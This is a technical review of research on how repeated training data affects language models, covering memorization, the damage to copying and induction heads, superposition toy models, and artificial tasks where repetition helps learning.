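- **Knowledge still to acquire:** units that the model can represent but has not fully learned. If a unit appears j times among U examples, r passes leave a fraction (1 − ηj/U)^r of it unlearned, where η is the learning rate. This part shrinks with every pass.
- **Fitted noise:** for a unit that appears j times, the noise fitted after r passes is σ²/j × [1 − (1 − ηj/U)^r]², where σ² is the variance of the noise. This part grows with every pass.

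Early passes help because the model learns knowledge faster than it fits noise. Suppose a unit makes up 1% of the examples and the learning rate is 0.5 (these numbers are illustrative, not from the paper). After 100 passes, the error from not knowing the unit has fallen by 63%, while the fitted noise has reached only 16% of its final level. After 500 passes, the error has fallen by 99% and the noise has reached 84% of its final level, so almost all further change is noise. This model adjusts its weights only once per pass, whereas a language model adjusts them many times, so only the trends apply to language models, not the pass counts.

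The team proves three results about the best number of passes. The first is that less noise raises it, which the team uses to explain why domains with low loss tolerated more repeats. The other two concern model size and assume that β is larger than α. If the amount of data is fixed, the best number of passes never increases with model size beyond a certain point. The units a larger model adds are rare and contribute little, so it mostly gains noise to fit. If data grows in proportion to the model, the best number of passes grows as U^(α/β), because the larger dataset contains more examples of each unit, which average out more of its noise.

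These predictions have the same directions as the team's measurements, but the second trend looks too strong. Their best repeat counts rose only slightly with model size. For a tenfold increase in data to raise the best count only from 5 to 6, α/β would have to be about 0.08. Since α must be greater than 1, β would have to be more than 12, which would make all but the first few units practically worthless. (This check is not in the paper.)

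The theory also has no second descent. The team's proof shows that when data grows in proportion to the model, the error falls to its lowest region and then keeps rising. The theory can explain why moderate repetition begins to do harm, but not why extreme repetition of a small pool does less harm. It doesn't include a separate supply of fresh text, which is what allows the recovery in the other accounts.

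### Storing examples in place of features

The clearest theoretical case of memorization displacing something general comes from a tiny network. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained networks to compress a list of 10,000 numbers into a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. In the simplest version, the middle layer had two dimensions. Each number, or feature, was zero in 99.9% of examples. Because so few features were active at once, the network could represent more than two of them in two dimensions with little interference, which is called superposition.

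What the network represented depended on the size of the training set. With few examples, it gave each example its own direction, evenly spaced around a circle, which worked for the training set but did not help on new data. With many examples, it gave directions to five of the underlying features and mostly left out the others. Test loss reached a local peak between these two regimes, although the data contained no mislabeled examples. The team found the same double descent with wider middle layers, and noted that weight decay and training length affected it.

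Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the work and then repeated a single example within a training set of 30,000 examples. Two or three copies changed nothing, but with five, the network represented the repeated example with its own direction and learned only four general features instead of five.

Calculating the trade-off roughly predicts this switch, although neither Jermyn nor the original team does so. Each example has about 10 active features and is scaled to a total squared size of 1, so each active feature contributes about 0.1. A given feature is active in about 30 of the 30,000 examples, so learning it removes about 3 units of squared error in total. Memorizing an example that appears r times removes about r units. Memorizing an example should therefore start to remove more error than learning a feature at slightly more than three copies, and Jermyn saw the switch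 between three and five.

In this network, the repeated example does take the place of a general feature. But the network had room for only about five directions, so storing one example took up about a fifth of its capacity. Henighan and colleagues call their theory naive and leave open whether it applies to real models. The bump in test loss also varied greatly, peaking at about 1.01 in the original experiment and reaching 5,000 in Jermyn's replication. Neither side could explain the difference.

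## What happens inside the models: copying and induction heads

Jermyn could see a repeated example replace a general feature in a network with room for about five directions. No one can inspect a language model that directly. Hernandez and colleagues instead chose one general skill, the copying that induction heads perform, and tested whether repeated data harmed it more than it harmed prediction overall.

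Repeated data worsened copying far more than it worsened the average loss. The evidence that it also damaged induction heads is weaker, and later studies have cast doubt on how much a model's other skills depend on those heads.

### Copying a paragraph eleven times

The copying test used the opening of a Harry Potter book, pasted 11 times in a row. The first copy is as hard to predict as any other text, but a model that can copy should predict the rest easily, so the average loss over the whole string mostly reflects copying. The team converted each loss into an effective model size by finding the size of undamaged model that copied equally well.

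With 3% of the training tokens repeated, at the most harmful repeat count, models of several sizes copied text as if they had a third of their parameters. On ordinary test text, their effective size fell by at most a factor of 1.15. A 300-million-parameter model with this damage would copy like one with 100 million parameters but predict new text like one with at least about 260 million. Repetition reduced effective size more for copying than for ordinary test text at every repeated fraction, and much more between 3% and 20%.

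A modest rise in loss can look large when expressed as a change in effective size, so the factor of 3 does not mean three times as many copying errors. But the comparison shows that the damaged models copied much worse than you would expect from their test loss.

For most models, loss fell over successive copies of the paragraph. For a two-layer model trained with 50% repeats at the worst repeat count, loss was much higher and did not fall at all, even after the model had just seen the same text ten times.

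The full paragraph has 1,463 characters, so the model might have had trouble with long contexts rather than with copying. To check, the team repeated the test with only the first 125 characters. The model still gained almost nothing from eleven copies, which together are shorter than one copy of the full paragraph. The damaged model also benefited less from earlier context on ordinary test text, but this effect was smaller than the harm to copying.

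### Prefix matching

A model might copy badly for many reasons, so the team also measured the prefix-matching scores of its attention heads. In this test, the model reads the same sequence of s random tokens twice. In the usual formula, which *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) sets out, a head's score is

score = average over i of A(s + i, i + 1),

where A(s + i, i + 1) is the share of its attention that the head gives to position i + 1 while the model reads position s + i. Position s + i holds the second copy of token i, and position i + 1 holds the token that followed the first copy. A head that always looked in exactly the right place would score 1.

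At a repeated fraction of 3%, prefix matching fell on average as if the models were 1.47 times smaller, compared with a factor of 3 for copying and at most 1.15 for test loss. (The paper's text also mentions a factor of 2 for prefix matching at this fraction, but its summary and figure both support 1.47 as the average.) Prefix matching suffered out of proportion to test loss only when the repeated fraction was low, whereas copying did so throughout. The team calls the prefix-matching evidence less conclusive.

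One exception was a small model with 1.5 million parameters, which stopped copying paragraphs altogether when trained with 50% repeats. Its test loss matched that of a model with 30,000 parameters, and its prefix matching was equal to that of a model with 2,000. Both figures are extrapolated far below the model sizes in the experiment, so they show little more than that prefix matching had almost disappeared.

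The score also measures only the first step of what an induction head does, which is to attend to the right earlier token. A head can do this and then fail to copy the token, or even make it less likely. Damage to this second step might help explain why copying fell further than prefix matching, but the 2022 results on repeated data do not include a measurement of it.

The extra harm on Python code followed the opposite pattern. It was clearest at repeated fractions of 50% and 90%, where it multiplied effective size by a further 0.84 and 0.75 on average. This doesn't fit well with the idea that lost copying drives the damage at low fractions. Godey and Artzi (2026) point out in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that code constantly refers back to the same variables and functions. A model that had become much worse at copying should therefore do disproportionately badly on code, even at 3%. However,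 the measurements were noisy and could have missed a small effect.

### Names in one- and two-layer models

The team looked at individual predictions in very small models made only of attention heads, trained with 10% repeats. In a one-layer model of this kind, a head can link the current token to an earlier one and raise the probability of some next token, but it cannot use another head's output. It copies using skip-trigrams, rules such as "if 'ters' appeared earlier and the current token is 'Pot', predict 'ters' again". Because the weights must already link "Pot" to "ters", the rule would fail on an invented surname such as "Zelbrick", which a true induction head can handle.

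A two-layer model can form simple induction heads. The table shows the clearest differences on the Harry Potter passage.

| Model | Token to predict | Trained on unique text | Trained with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | "ters" after "Pot" | over 97% | under 4% |
| Two layers | "ley" in the second "Dursley" | 92% | 10% |
| Two layers | "leys" in the second "Dursleys" | 44% | 4.9% |
| Two layers | "ley" in "unDursleyish" | 68% | 0.4% |

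"UnDursleyish" requires what the team calls fuzzy copying. The word is new, but most of its pieces have appeared before, so the model has to recognize a familiar name inside it. The two models' odds for "ley" differed by a factor of about 500. The team considers this exactly the kind of failure that broken induction heads should produce.

These are hand-picked examples from one passage. In the one-layer comparison, the control model did better on most of the repeated names. The pattern was less obvious in the two-layer comparison, where the model trained with repeats sometimes did slightly better.

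One-layer models have no induction heads, so the one-layer result also shows that repeated data can harm copying without harming induction heads. One-layer attention-only models also did worst at an intermediate repeat count, so the peak in loss can occur without damage to induction heads, although such damage could still add to the harm in deeper models.

### What the 2022 tests leave open

In an attention-only model, each head adds its own contribution directly to the score of every possible next token, so researchers can separate the contributions. Hernandez's team used this to investigate why a damaged two-layer model copied badly. Its induction head might have been responding more weakly, or other heads might have outweighed it. The team found only faint signs of both.

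Hernandez and colleagues suggest that in the two-layer model that gained nothing from extra copies, pressure to memorize caused a skip-trigram head to replace the induction head entirely. That would explain the flat curve, because a head that relies on stored token pairs does not predict a paragraph any better when it appears again. But this is an interpretation of the model's behavior, and when the team separated the contributions of individual heads, one head still looked like an induction head in both the damaged model and the control, although these may not have been the same runs.

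The team did not count how many parameters the models used for memorization, and listed this as future work. They also did not repair the heads or block memorization to see whether copying recovered. Copying and prefix matching both declined where memorization was most harmful. This is consistent with memorized text displacing the circuit, but also with memorization damaging many parts of the network at once, with copying the most fragile.

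No study published since 2022 appears to have measured induction heads again in models trained on deliberately repeated text. Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated the basic experiment in 2026 but measured only test loss. Vera Zúñiga's *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (September 2026) still relied on the original paper for the claim that repeated data damages these heads.

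The public Pythia models come in two versions, one trained on a standard corpus and one on a deduplicated copy. Comparing their heads would be an easier substitute, but Vera Zúñiga explains that it would not be a clean test, because the version meant to have less repetition also repeated its data. It trained on about 300 billion tokens from a corpus of about 207 billion, so it went through that corpus roughly 1.45 times.

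### Which skills depend on induction heads

If repeated data does damage induction heads, the consequences depend on what else those heads support. Research on this question uses "in-context learning" in two senses. Olsson and colleagues use it to mean the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Others use it to mean few-shot learning, in which the model completes a task after several worked examples in the prompt.

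In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two senses in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing each head's output with its average. Besides induction heads, they studied function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. The two groups barely overlap, but heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other. Disabling induction heads can therefore also disable heads that represent the task.

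To avoid this, they removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still lowered accuracy sharply. The results were reversed for Olsson's measure, where induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank in larger models.

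Harm to induction heads should therefore mainly reduce how much a model benefits from long context, and affect few-shot learning less. This conclusion is least certain for small models like many of those in the 2022 experiment, because in Yin and Steinhardt's 70-million-parameter model the two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy.

Training length may matter too. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy the meaning of whole words. Removing the token-copying heads from Meta's Llama-2-7b did not affect its ability to give synonyms, but removing them from Pythia-6.9b made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models in the study on at least 2 trillion, so its two copying mechanisms may not have fully separated. The models in the repeated-data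 experiment were trained on only 0.1 trillion. If short training explains Pythia's result, damage to their induction heads could have affected more abilities than it would in a modern model.

Comparing finished models gives little evidence about whether induction-head scores track the ability to use context. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.57 between the score of a model's strongest induction head and the model's gain from context, but with only eight models this could easily be chance (p = 0.139). All eight also had a head that scored at least 0.87, which left little variation in the top scores to relate to that gain.

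Changes to a model's architecture can decrease or increase its reliance on induction heads. Godey and Artzi added a component that copies tokens directly from the context. Their models predicted text better and retrieved information from long documents more accurately, while relying on fewer induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds that models tend more toward learning from context, and rely more on induction heads, when their developers add layers during training or run the same layers several times. A low number of induction heads is therefore poor evidence of weak copying if another component can copy tokens, but the 2022 models had no such component.

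### Training without a reward for copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called HAPAX, which ignores the loss on the second token of any adjacent pair that has already occurred in the model's context. The second time "Potter" appears, for example, the model is not trained to predict "ter" after "Pot". HAPAX removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. The team trained one model with a billion parameters this way and another in the ordinary way.

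| Measure | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, early in training (step 5,000) | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads with a prefix-matching score above 80%, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Average accuracy on 34 few-shot tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Same tasks, with the correct answer never among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A third model, which ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy at the same stage. The loss of copying therefore did not come from having fewer tokens to learn from. By the end of training, the HAPAX model had recovered somewhat, but its accuracy at repeating random tokens was still 66% below the ordinary model's.

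The 34 tasks require answers that the model cannot just copy, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". In some tasks, however, many questions share the same few answers, so a correct answer can appear in the examples by chance. Excluding those cases reversed the ranking, which suggests that part of the ordinary model's score came from copying. Function-vector heads also developed normally under HAPAX, which makes it less likely that the simpler induction heads help them form. Yin and Steinhardt had suspected this link after seeing some function-vector heads start out as induction heads.

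Poor copying can still raise the loss a lot. At step 5,000, the HAPAX model's loss on held-out text was 3.76 nats, against 2.67 for the ordinary model. Part of this gap is an artifact of HAPAX training, which rewards a model for predicting that text won't repeat. But nearly a third of the tokens could be predicted by copying, so any damage to copying directly raises the average loss.

The 2022 result could also mean that the models lost some ability to copy and little else. At a repeated fraction of 3%, a 1.15-fold loss of effective size corresponds to a rise in test loss of about 0.04 nats. If 31.7% of the test tokens were copyable, a rise of about 0.13 nats on those tokens alone would account for all of it. No one has measured the test loss separately for copyable and other tokens, and the Python results give some reason to doubt this explanation.

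HAPAX weakens copying by removing the reward for it. Repeated data cannot work the same way, because when 3% of the tokens come from a memorized pool, the other 97% reward copying as much as before. The study shows that other skills can survive the loss of copying, but it does not explain why memorization would cause that loss.

### Extra practice at copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the reverse and gave models extra practice at copying. They inserted snippets into ordinary training text, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. A snippet preceded about half of the natural passages at the start of training, and this share then fell steadily to zero. They trained models with 130 million, 500 million and one billion parameters, three times each, using the same total compute as for models trained only on natural text.

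At the two smaller sizes, practice led models to form slightly more induction heads, and to form them in earlier layers. It did not clearly improve results on 14 standard benchmarks or on 19 simple few-shot tasks, such as capitalizing a word or picking an item from a list. It also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, by about 0.17 nats at the smallest size and 0.06 at the largest. This may be partly because the snippets replaced some of the natural text.

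The paper's abstract states that practice reliably increased induction-head activity, but it did not do so in the largest models. At one billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had earlier and stronger induction peaks, and 12 of its heads had a positive copying score, compared with 6. It also did best on the simple few-shot tasks. The results from the largest models therefore fit the view that induction heads support few-shot learning, but those from the smaller models are evidence against it.

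When the researchers disabled the strongest induction heads in every layer, performance on the simple tasks fell by 19.5% in the ordinary billion-parameter model and by 14.5% in the one that had practiced. Disabling random heads lowered performance by 4.0% and 2.6%, respectively. The practiced model may have spread copying over several interchangeable heads, so losing one mattered less. At the smallest size, disabling random heads in the ordinary model improved its score by 17%, so small differences in these results mean little. The test also did not exclude induction heads that double as function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt had found that this overlap inflates the apparent importance of induction.

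These results make prefix matching a doubtful measure of a model's ability. A model can have more induction activity without performing better, and two models with similar scores can depend on their induction heads to different degrees. The fall in prefix matching under repeated data is informative mainly because the models also got worse at copying.

### Transplanting the circuit

The strongest evidence that an induction circuit improves ordinary prediction comes from *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers trained a 127-million-parameter model on 100 million words of English, discarded its vocabulary and everything tied to it, kept the internal layers, and trained the result on new English text. After 30 million words, this "donor" model's loss was about 0.22 nats lower than that of a model started from random weights.

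To find the source of this head start, the researchers copied selected parts of the donor into a randomly initialized model. They also replaced those parts of the donor with random weights.

| Starting point | Share of the head start |
|---|---|
| Random model with the donor's first layer | 14% |
| The same, plus six random heads from the donor's other circuit layers | 37% |
| The same first layer, plus the donor's six circuit heads | 79% |
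| Random model with a circuit built by hand | 102% |
| Donor with the circuit's parts replaced by random weights | 6% |

The six heads in the circuit were four induction heads and the two earlier heads that give them information about preceding tokens. The hand-built version contained none of the donor's weights and no knowledge of English, so its benefit must have come from what the circuit does.

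The benefit was temporary. A model that started from random weights formed its own induction heads after roughly 15 to 30 million words, and by 300 million words the advantage from the donor was too small to distinguish from noise. Fittschen and colleagues did not test in-context learning, so their result concerns only the loss on ordinary text.

The short delay makes slow learning a less likely explanation for the 2022 damage. Thirty million words is about 42 million tokens, and each of the 2022 models trained on 100 billion tokens. If a model still cannot copy after more than 2,000 times as much text, something has probably blocked or broken its copying circuit, though the models differ too much to be sure.

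Lack of space is also an incomplete explanation. Based on the model's dimensions, the six heads contain about 1.2 million parameters, or 1% of the total. (The paper gives only the size of the whole transplant, 7.7% of the model, which is mostly a first layer that the rest of the network also uses.) A circuit this small should fit into a model even when memorized text fills much of it. If memorization displaces induction heads in larger models, it may do so by taking over those particular heads or disturbing the signals they depend on.

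To test whether a missing circuit causes most of the harm from repeated data, researchers could transplant an intact circuit into a damaged model, train the model briefly on fresh text, and compare its recovery with that of a damaged model given random heads. If it does, the model given the intact circuit should recover much faster. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

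## Small artificial tasks: when repetition helps or hurts general solutions

In a small artificial task, the experimenter chooses the rule that generates every answer, so they can see when a general solution appears and whether repetition delays it. Nobody wrote down the rules behind a language model's training text, so researchers have to infer the model's general skills from its behavior and attention patterns.

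On several of these tasks, models learn the general solution sooner when their training data is repeated, and some learn it only then. These results are evidence against the claim that repeated data necessarily harms a model's general skills.

### A repeated pool that improves learning

Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, trained transformers of 22 million to 35 million parameters on three mathematical problems. One was to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers up to a million. Another was to find the remainder when the product of two such numbers is divided by 67. The third was to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix, which are numbers that describe how it stretches space. A program generated all the examples, so the researchers could control how often each one appeared, which is hard to do with web text.

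In two-set training, a model draws a fixed share of its examples from a small random pool and the rest from a much larger supply. The 2022 language experiment used nearly the same design. In the runs below, the small pool supplied 25% of the training examples, compared with 10% of the tokens in the best-known language runs.

| Task | Other examples | Pool size | Repeat count | With the pool | Without it |
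|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCD | 100 million, seen about 4.5 times each | 50,000 | 3,000 | 69 of 100 divisors | 27 of 100 |
| GCD | Always new | 50,000 | 3,000 | 67 of 100 divisors | 25 of 100 |
| Multiplication | Always new | 2.5 million | 60 | 15 of 26 models succeeded | 0 of 30 |
| Eigenvalues, 10 × 10 matrices | Always new | 15,000 to 960,000 | 130 to 8,300 | 9 of 105 models succeeded | 0 of 5 |

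The GCD score is the number of divisors from 1 to 100 that a model could identify. Success meant 99% accuracy on multiplication and more than 60% on the eigenvalue task.

Repetition made the most striking difference in multiplication, where more than half of the models with a repeated pool mastered the task, while models that saw only new examples always answered 0, which is right about 3% of the time. The eigenvalue result is much weaker evidence that repetition helps. Nine of 105 models with a repeated pool succeeded and all five without one failed, but five runs with the same success rate as the pool models would all fail about 64% of the time.

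Repeating the whole dataset helped too. These are the average results for multiplication after 600 million training examples:

| Distinct examples | Average repeat count | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 4% |
| 25 million | 24 | 40% |
| 50 million | 12 | 60% |
| 100 million | 6 | 5% |
| Always new | 1 | 3% |

In these tasks, an intermediate number of repeats gives the best result, although it gave the worst in the language experiments. With 10 million distinct examples or fewer, the models overfitted before they learned the rule. With 100 million, they took longer, and 5 of 19 had mastered the task after 2 billion training examples. No model trained only on new examples had learned it by then.

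Charton and Kempe tried to find out what makes the repeated pool useful. Filling it with easier or more informative examples worked little or no better than choosing them at random. Thousands of repeats were not essential either. The GCD score still reached 62 when a pool of 250,000 examples was replaced each time the model had seen them 25 times. However, each batch needed to mix examples from the pool and the larger supply. When all 64 examples in a batch came from just one of the two, the GCD score never rose above 15. Chudnovsky and colleagues also shuffled their repeated documents among fresh ones, so a lack of mixing probably does not explain why repetition harmed their language models.

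The results contradict the idea that repetition always harms general learning. It is less clear whether memorization helps, because the benefit of repetition may not depend on the model memorizing the repeated examples. Charton and Kempe write only that repetition, "and possibly memorization", fosters learning.

### Why a small dataset can speed up learning

A later explanation suggests that what the model learns from the repeated examples hardly matters. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied a task called sparse parity. The input is a list of 20 values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of six of them, which the network has to identify. A two-layer network trained on 16,384 examples solved the task in 1,500 steps, while one trained on all 1,048,576 possible inputs took more than 2,000. Every step processed the whole dataset, so training on the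 smaller dataset used about a hundredth of the compute.

The first layer has to find the six relevant values, but the size of its updates depends on the second layer's weights, which start out very small. Accidental correlations between inputs and answers are stronger in smaller samples, with a typical size proportional to 1/√N for N examples. These correlations make the second layer's weights grow quickly, which speeds up learning in the first layer. In the team's theoretical version, training switches to the full data once this has happened.

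If this is right, the sample does not need correct answers. Liu and colleagues trained networks briefly on a small set with random answers and then on the real task, and the speed-up was about as large as with correct answers. Adjusting the starting weights or learning rate of each layer also shrank the benefit of a small dataset, and sometimes removed it, so repetition may be compensating for poor training settings. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the GCD experiments, but they found that starting with random answers also helped transformers learn modular addition.

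They do not expect to see this benefit in many ordinary text corpora, which already contain near-duplicates and lack the clear structure of an algorithm. They also note that linear regression shows no such speed-up, and suggest that the speed-up requires a problem on which training can get stuck. This may be why repetition only did harm in the regression model of Chudnovsky and colleagues.

The benefit of repetition varies even among clear-cut rules. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) compared rules for updating a row of cells, each 0 or 1, based on each cell and its two neighbors. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 exactly when its neighbors differ, so neither neighbor is informative alone. Networks took longer to learn this rule as the dataset grew beyond a certain size. Larger datasets caused no such slowdown under Rule 110, where partial information already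 helps.

Small samples of Rule 90 contain chance correlations between a single neighbor and the answer, and the researchers suspected that these help the network start learning. They then created such correlations deliberately by training on rows with more 1s than 0s. With larger datasets, this training let networks learn Rule 90 in fewer steps, even though the test rows had no such imbalance.

### Repetition and the timing of induction heads

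Copying from context is the skill most relevant to the language experiments. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) asked why models acquire this skill so suddenly and whether repetition changes the timing. They studied sparse attention, in which a head attends to only one or a few positions, as induction heads do.

In the simplest task, the model receives a sequence of T random vectors, each with d numbers, and must output a fixed transformation of the last one. It has to learn both to attend to the last vector and to transform it correctly. At first it spreads its attention evenly, so the last vector gets only 1/T of the attention, and the weights that transform it learn slowly. Attention cannot improve until these weights are at least partly right. Once they are, better attention and better weights reinforce each other, and the loss drops abruptly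 after a long plateau.

Repetition can shorten the plateau in two ways:

- **Within a context:** the relevant vector appears B times in the same sequence. It then starts with B times as much attention, and the predicted length of the plateau is proportional to T√d / B.
- **Across training examples:** one particular vector fills the relevant position in a share p of all sequences. The model soon learns to transform this vector, which draws attention to the right position and helps it learn the others. The predicted length is proportional to T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²).

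With 64 numbers per vector, the second formula implies that repetition shortens the plateau by a factor of about 1.2 when p is 10% and 4 when p is 50%. Both formulas closely matched simulations of the simplified model. In an ordinary two-layer transformer, doubling the repeats within a context shortened the plateau by a factor of about 1.7 instead of the predicted 2. Repetition across examples also shortened the plateau, but its length no longer followed a simple formula.

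The team then tested associative recall, in which the model reads a list of paired tokens, then one token from the list, and has to name its partner. Transformers typically solve this with an induction head. The training sequences contained repetition, but the test sequences did not. Repetition within a context made the skill appear up to about 4 times sooner, and repetition across examples up to about 2 times sooner. The formulas do not give exact predictions for this task because it requires two attention layers to develop together, but the team had expected repetition within a context to help more than repetition across examples.

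Only repetition across examples resembles training on a repeated pool of documents, and only loosely. Zucchet and colleagues made two tokens the lookup target more often, while the rest of each sequence kept changing. When a document repeats, its whole context repeats too, so a model can memorize the continuation without learning to look anything up.

Too much repetition caused problems even in their task. Some models learned shortcuts that failed on ordinary sequences, although with large amounts of repetition, test accuracy began to rise late in training. The team also describes the advantage of repetition across examples as temporary, because in the simplified model repetition slows learning in the long run. Repetition could therefore help induction heads early in training and still cause the damage to copying that Hernandez and colleagues found at the end of much longer runs.

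### Do memorization and generalization compete for space or time?

Whether a model memorizes its data or learns a general rule may depend on its capacity. In this explanation, the model memorizes as much as it can and generalizes only when the data no longer fits. Another possible explanation is that the outcome depends on which solution develops first. Even if the network has room for both, the first solution removes most of the error, so little is left to drive learning of the other.

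Experiments can test whether timing or capacity decides the outcome. If timing does, slowing one circuit should change the outcome even when the network's size stays the same. If capacity does, the outcome should depend on how much the network can represent, and longer training should not overcome that limit.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024) tested this on a small transformer in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*. They created K random items and randomly assigned each item one of two labels. The network received 100 labeled items followed by a copy of one of them, and had to predict the copy's label. It could memorize all K labels or learn to find the matching item and copy its label. They tested for copying with new items and for memorization with lists that omitted the matching item.

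The outcome changed sharply at about 10,000 items. With far fewer, the network memorized and never learned to copy, while with far more it learned to copy without memorizing. Near the threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either learned to copy fairly quickly or never did.

To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy built a simpler model that adds the outputs of a memorizing part and a copying part. Two numbers describe copying: β, how sharply attention picks out the matching item, and w, how strongly the head passes on its label. Early in training, β grows at the rate

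dβ/dt = (c / N) × w × e^β,

where N is the number of labeled items in the list and c is the average error that the memorizing part still makes. The equation for w contains the same factor, c/N. At the start c is about one half, and it falls toward zero as the network memorizes the labels. Memorization can therefore stop copying from developing without taking over any of its parameters.

Copying appears only if it develops before c has fallen too far. It takes time proportional to N to develop, and in separate measurements the time before memorization was complete grew roughly as K^0.7. The threshold for K should therefore grow as N^(1/0.7), or about N^1.43. The measured exponent in the original transformer was 1.41.

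Capacity could not have set this threshold, because the memorizing part could learn up to 50,000 labels, five times the threshold. Nguyen and Reddy do not rule out a role for capacity in other networks.

The equation also suggests that this kind of competition is too weak to explain the language results. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, every training example comes from the set that the network can memorize, but in the best-known language runs, nine tenths of the text is not repeated. Even if the memorized pool contributes no error, c falls by only about a tenth, so copying should take roughly 11% longer to develop. This extension of the equation is not in their paper. That delay could not account for poor copying after 100 billion tokens.

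### One threshold from timing and another from capacity

Reddy later studied a task in which both timing and capacity matter. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer networks to predict the next state in sequences from K Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between states, here ten of them, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

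A memorizing network identifies which of the K chains produced the sequence and uses stored probabilities for that chain. A general solution works for any chain. It looks back at earlier occurrences of the current state and counts what came next, using a kind of induction head. The result depended on the number of chains:

| Number of chains | What the network learns |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | It memorizes the chains and never forms the induction head |
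| About 94 to 7,000 | It forms the induction head but eventually switches to memorized chains |
| More than about 7,000 | It keeps the general solution |

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the network learns the induction circuit compared with how quickly it memorizes. When the researchers slowed the learning of the induction circuit, the threshold roughly doubled, even though the network's structure stayed the same. When they sped up memorization by giving one of the later layers the identity of the current chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. Networks near the threshold also split into two groups, as in Nguyen and Reddy's experiment.

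The upper threshold seems to depend on how many chains the network can store and retrieve. As the number of chains approached 7,000, the time before memorization took over grew so steeply that the team had to estimate the threshold by extrapolation. Another estimate, based on how many chains the networks memorized, gave about 5,000. In a simplified network, removing one layer from the part that converts a chain's identity into predictions reduced the threshold tenfold, but adding a layer to the part that identifies the chain barely changed it.

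In this task, timing determines whether the general circuit forms, and capacity determines whether it lasts. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, a 2026 theory paper about a different task, finds a similar order of events. In its model, if the training tasks are varied enough, the general solution appears first and a specialized one later replaces it. More variety makes the general solution last longer.

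Charton and Kempe's results suggest that both timing and capacity matter. In one experiment, they trained ten models on the same 200,000 eigenvalue examples, changing only the random starting weights. Six began to overfit after about ten passes and never exceeded about 2% accuracy. The other four found the solution, reached more than 95%, and did not overfit until about 50 passes. The outcome seems to depend on whether a model finds the solution before it starts to overfit.

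Their multiplication results look more like a capacity limit. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, at which a 35-million-parameter model could store the answers to about 21 million examples. Models trained on 10 million distinct examples never learned the rule, but some trained on 25 million did. This comparison is not in either paper, and the agreement could be a coincidence.

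### What might reconcile these results with language pretraining

An arithmetic problem has one correct answer, so memorizing it never conflicts with the general rule. Text is less predictable, and a model that memorizes a passage also memorizes its accidental details. This could explain why repetition helps in arithmetic and hurts in language, but researchers have tested this explanation only indirectly, by giving models wrong answers to memorize.

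In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models trained on arithmetic with about 80% wrong labels still recovered the correct rule internally, but fitting the wrong answers suppressed it in their output. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found a milder effect in synthetic reasoning tasks, where memorizing wrong labels only slightly shifted the activity of existing neurons. Noise can therefore hide a general solution without destroying it. A more direct test would add increasing amounts of noise to two-set training and check whether the repeated pool becomes harmful.

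Repetition can also help language models, so noisy text cannot be the whole explanation. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when models are fine-tuned on long, written-out reasoning, more passes over a smaller dataset give much better results than fewer passes over a larger one, for the same number of training updates. The paper does not explain why. These models had already finished pretraining, and the paper measured performance on reasoning benchmarks instead of loss on general text.

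Another possible explanation is that repetition helps with skills a model has not yet learned and harms those it has. The artificial tasks partly support this: when models had 50 million distinct GCD examples, two-set training gave a large early lead, but ordinary training had almost caught up after a billion examples. Language models usually learn to copy early, as they did in the transplant experiments by Fittschen and colleagues, so any head start from repetition would have disappeared long before 100 billion tokens, leaving only the lasting harm. To test this, researchers would have to track copying from the start of a language model's training with a repeated pool, which the 2022 and 2026 studies do not report doing. Repetition might still help with harder skills that a language model has not learned by the end of pretraining, and a small improvement could go unnoticed in the average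 loss.

Researchers have tested model size more directly, but mostly in tasks that don't mix a repeated pool with fresh data. Liu and colleagues found that the advantage of a small dataset shrank in wider networks but grew in deeper ones and on harder tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that widening a network's feedforward layers made it more likely to memorize. This fits either explanation, since a wider network can store more and may also memorize faster.

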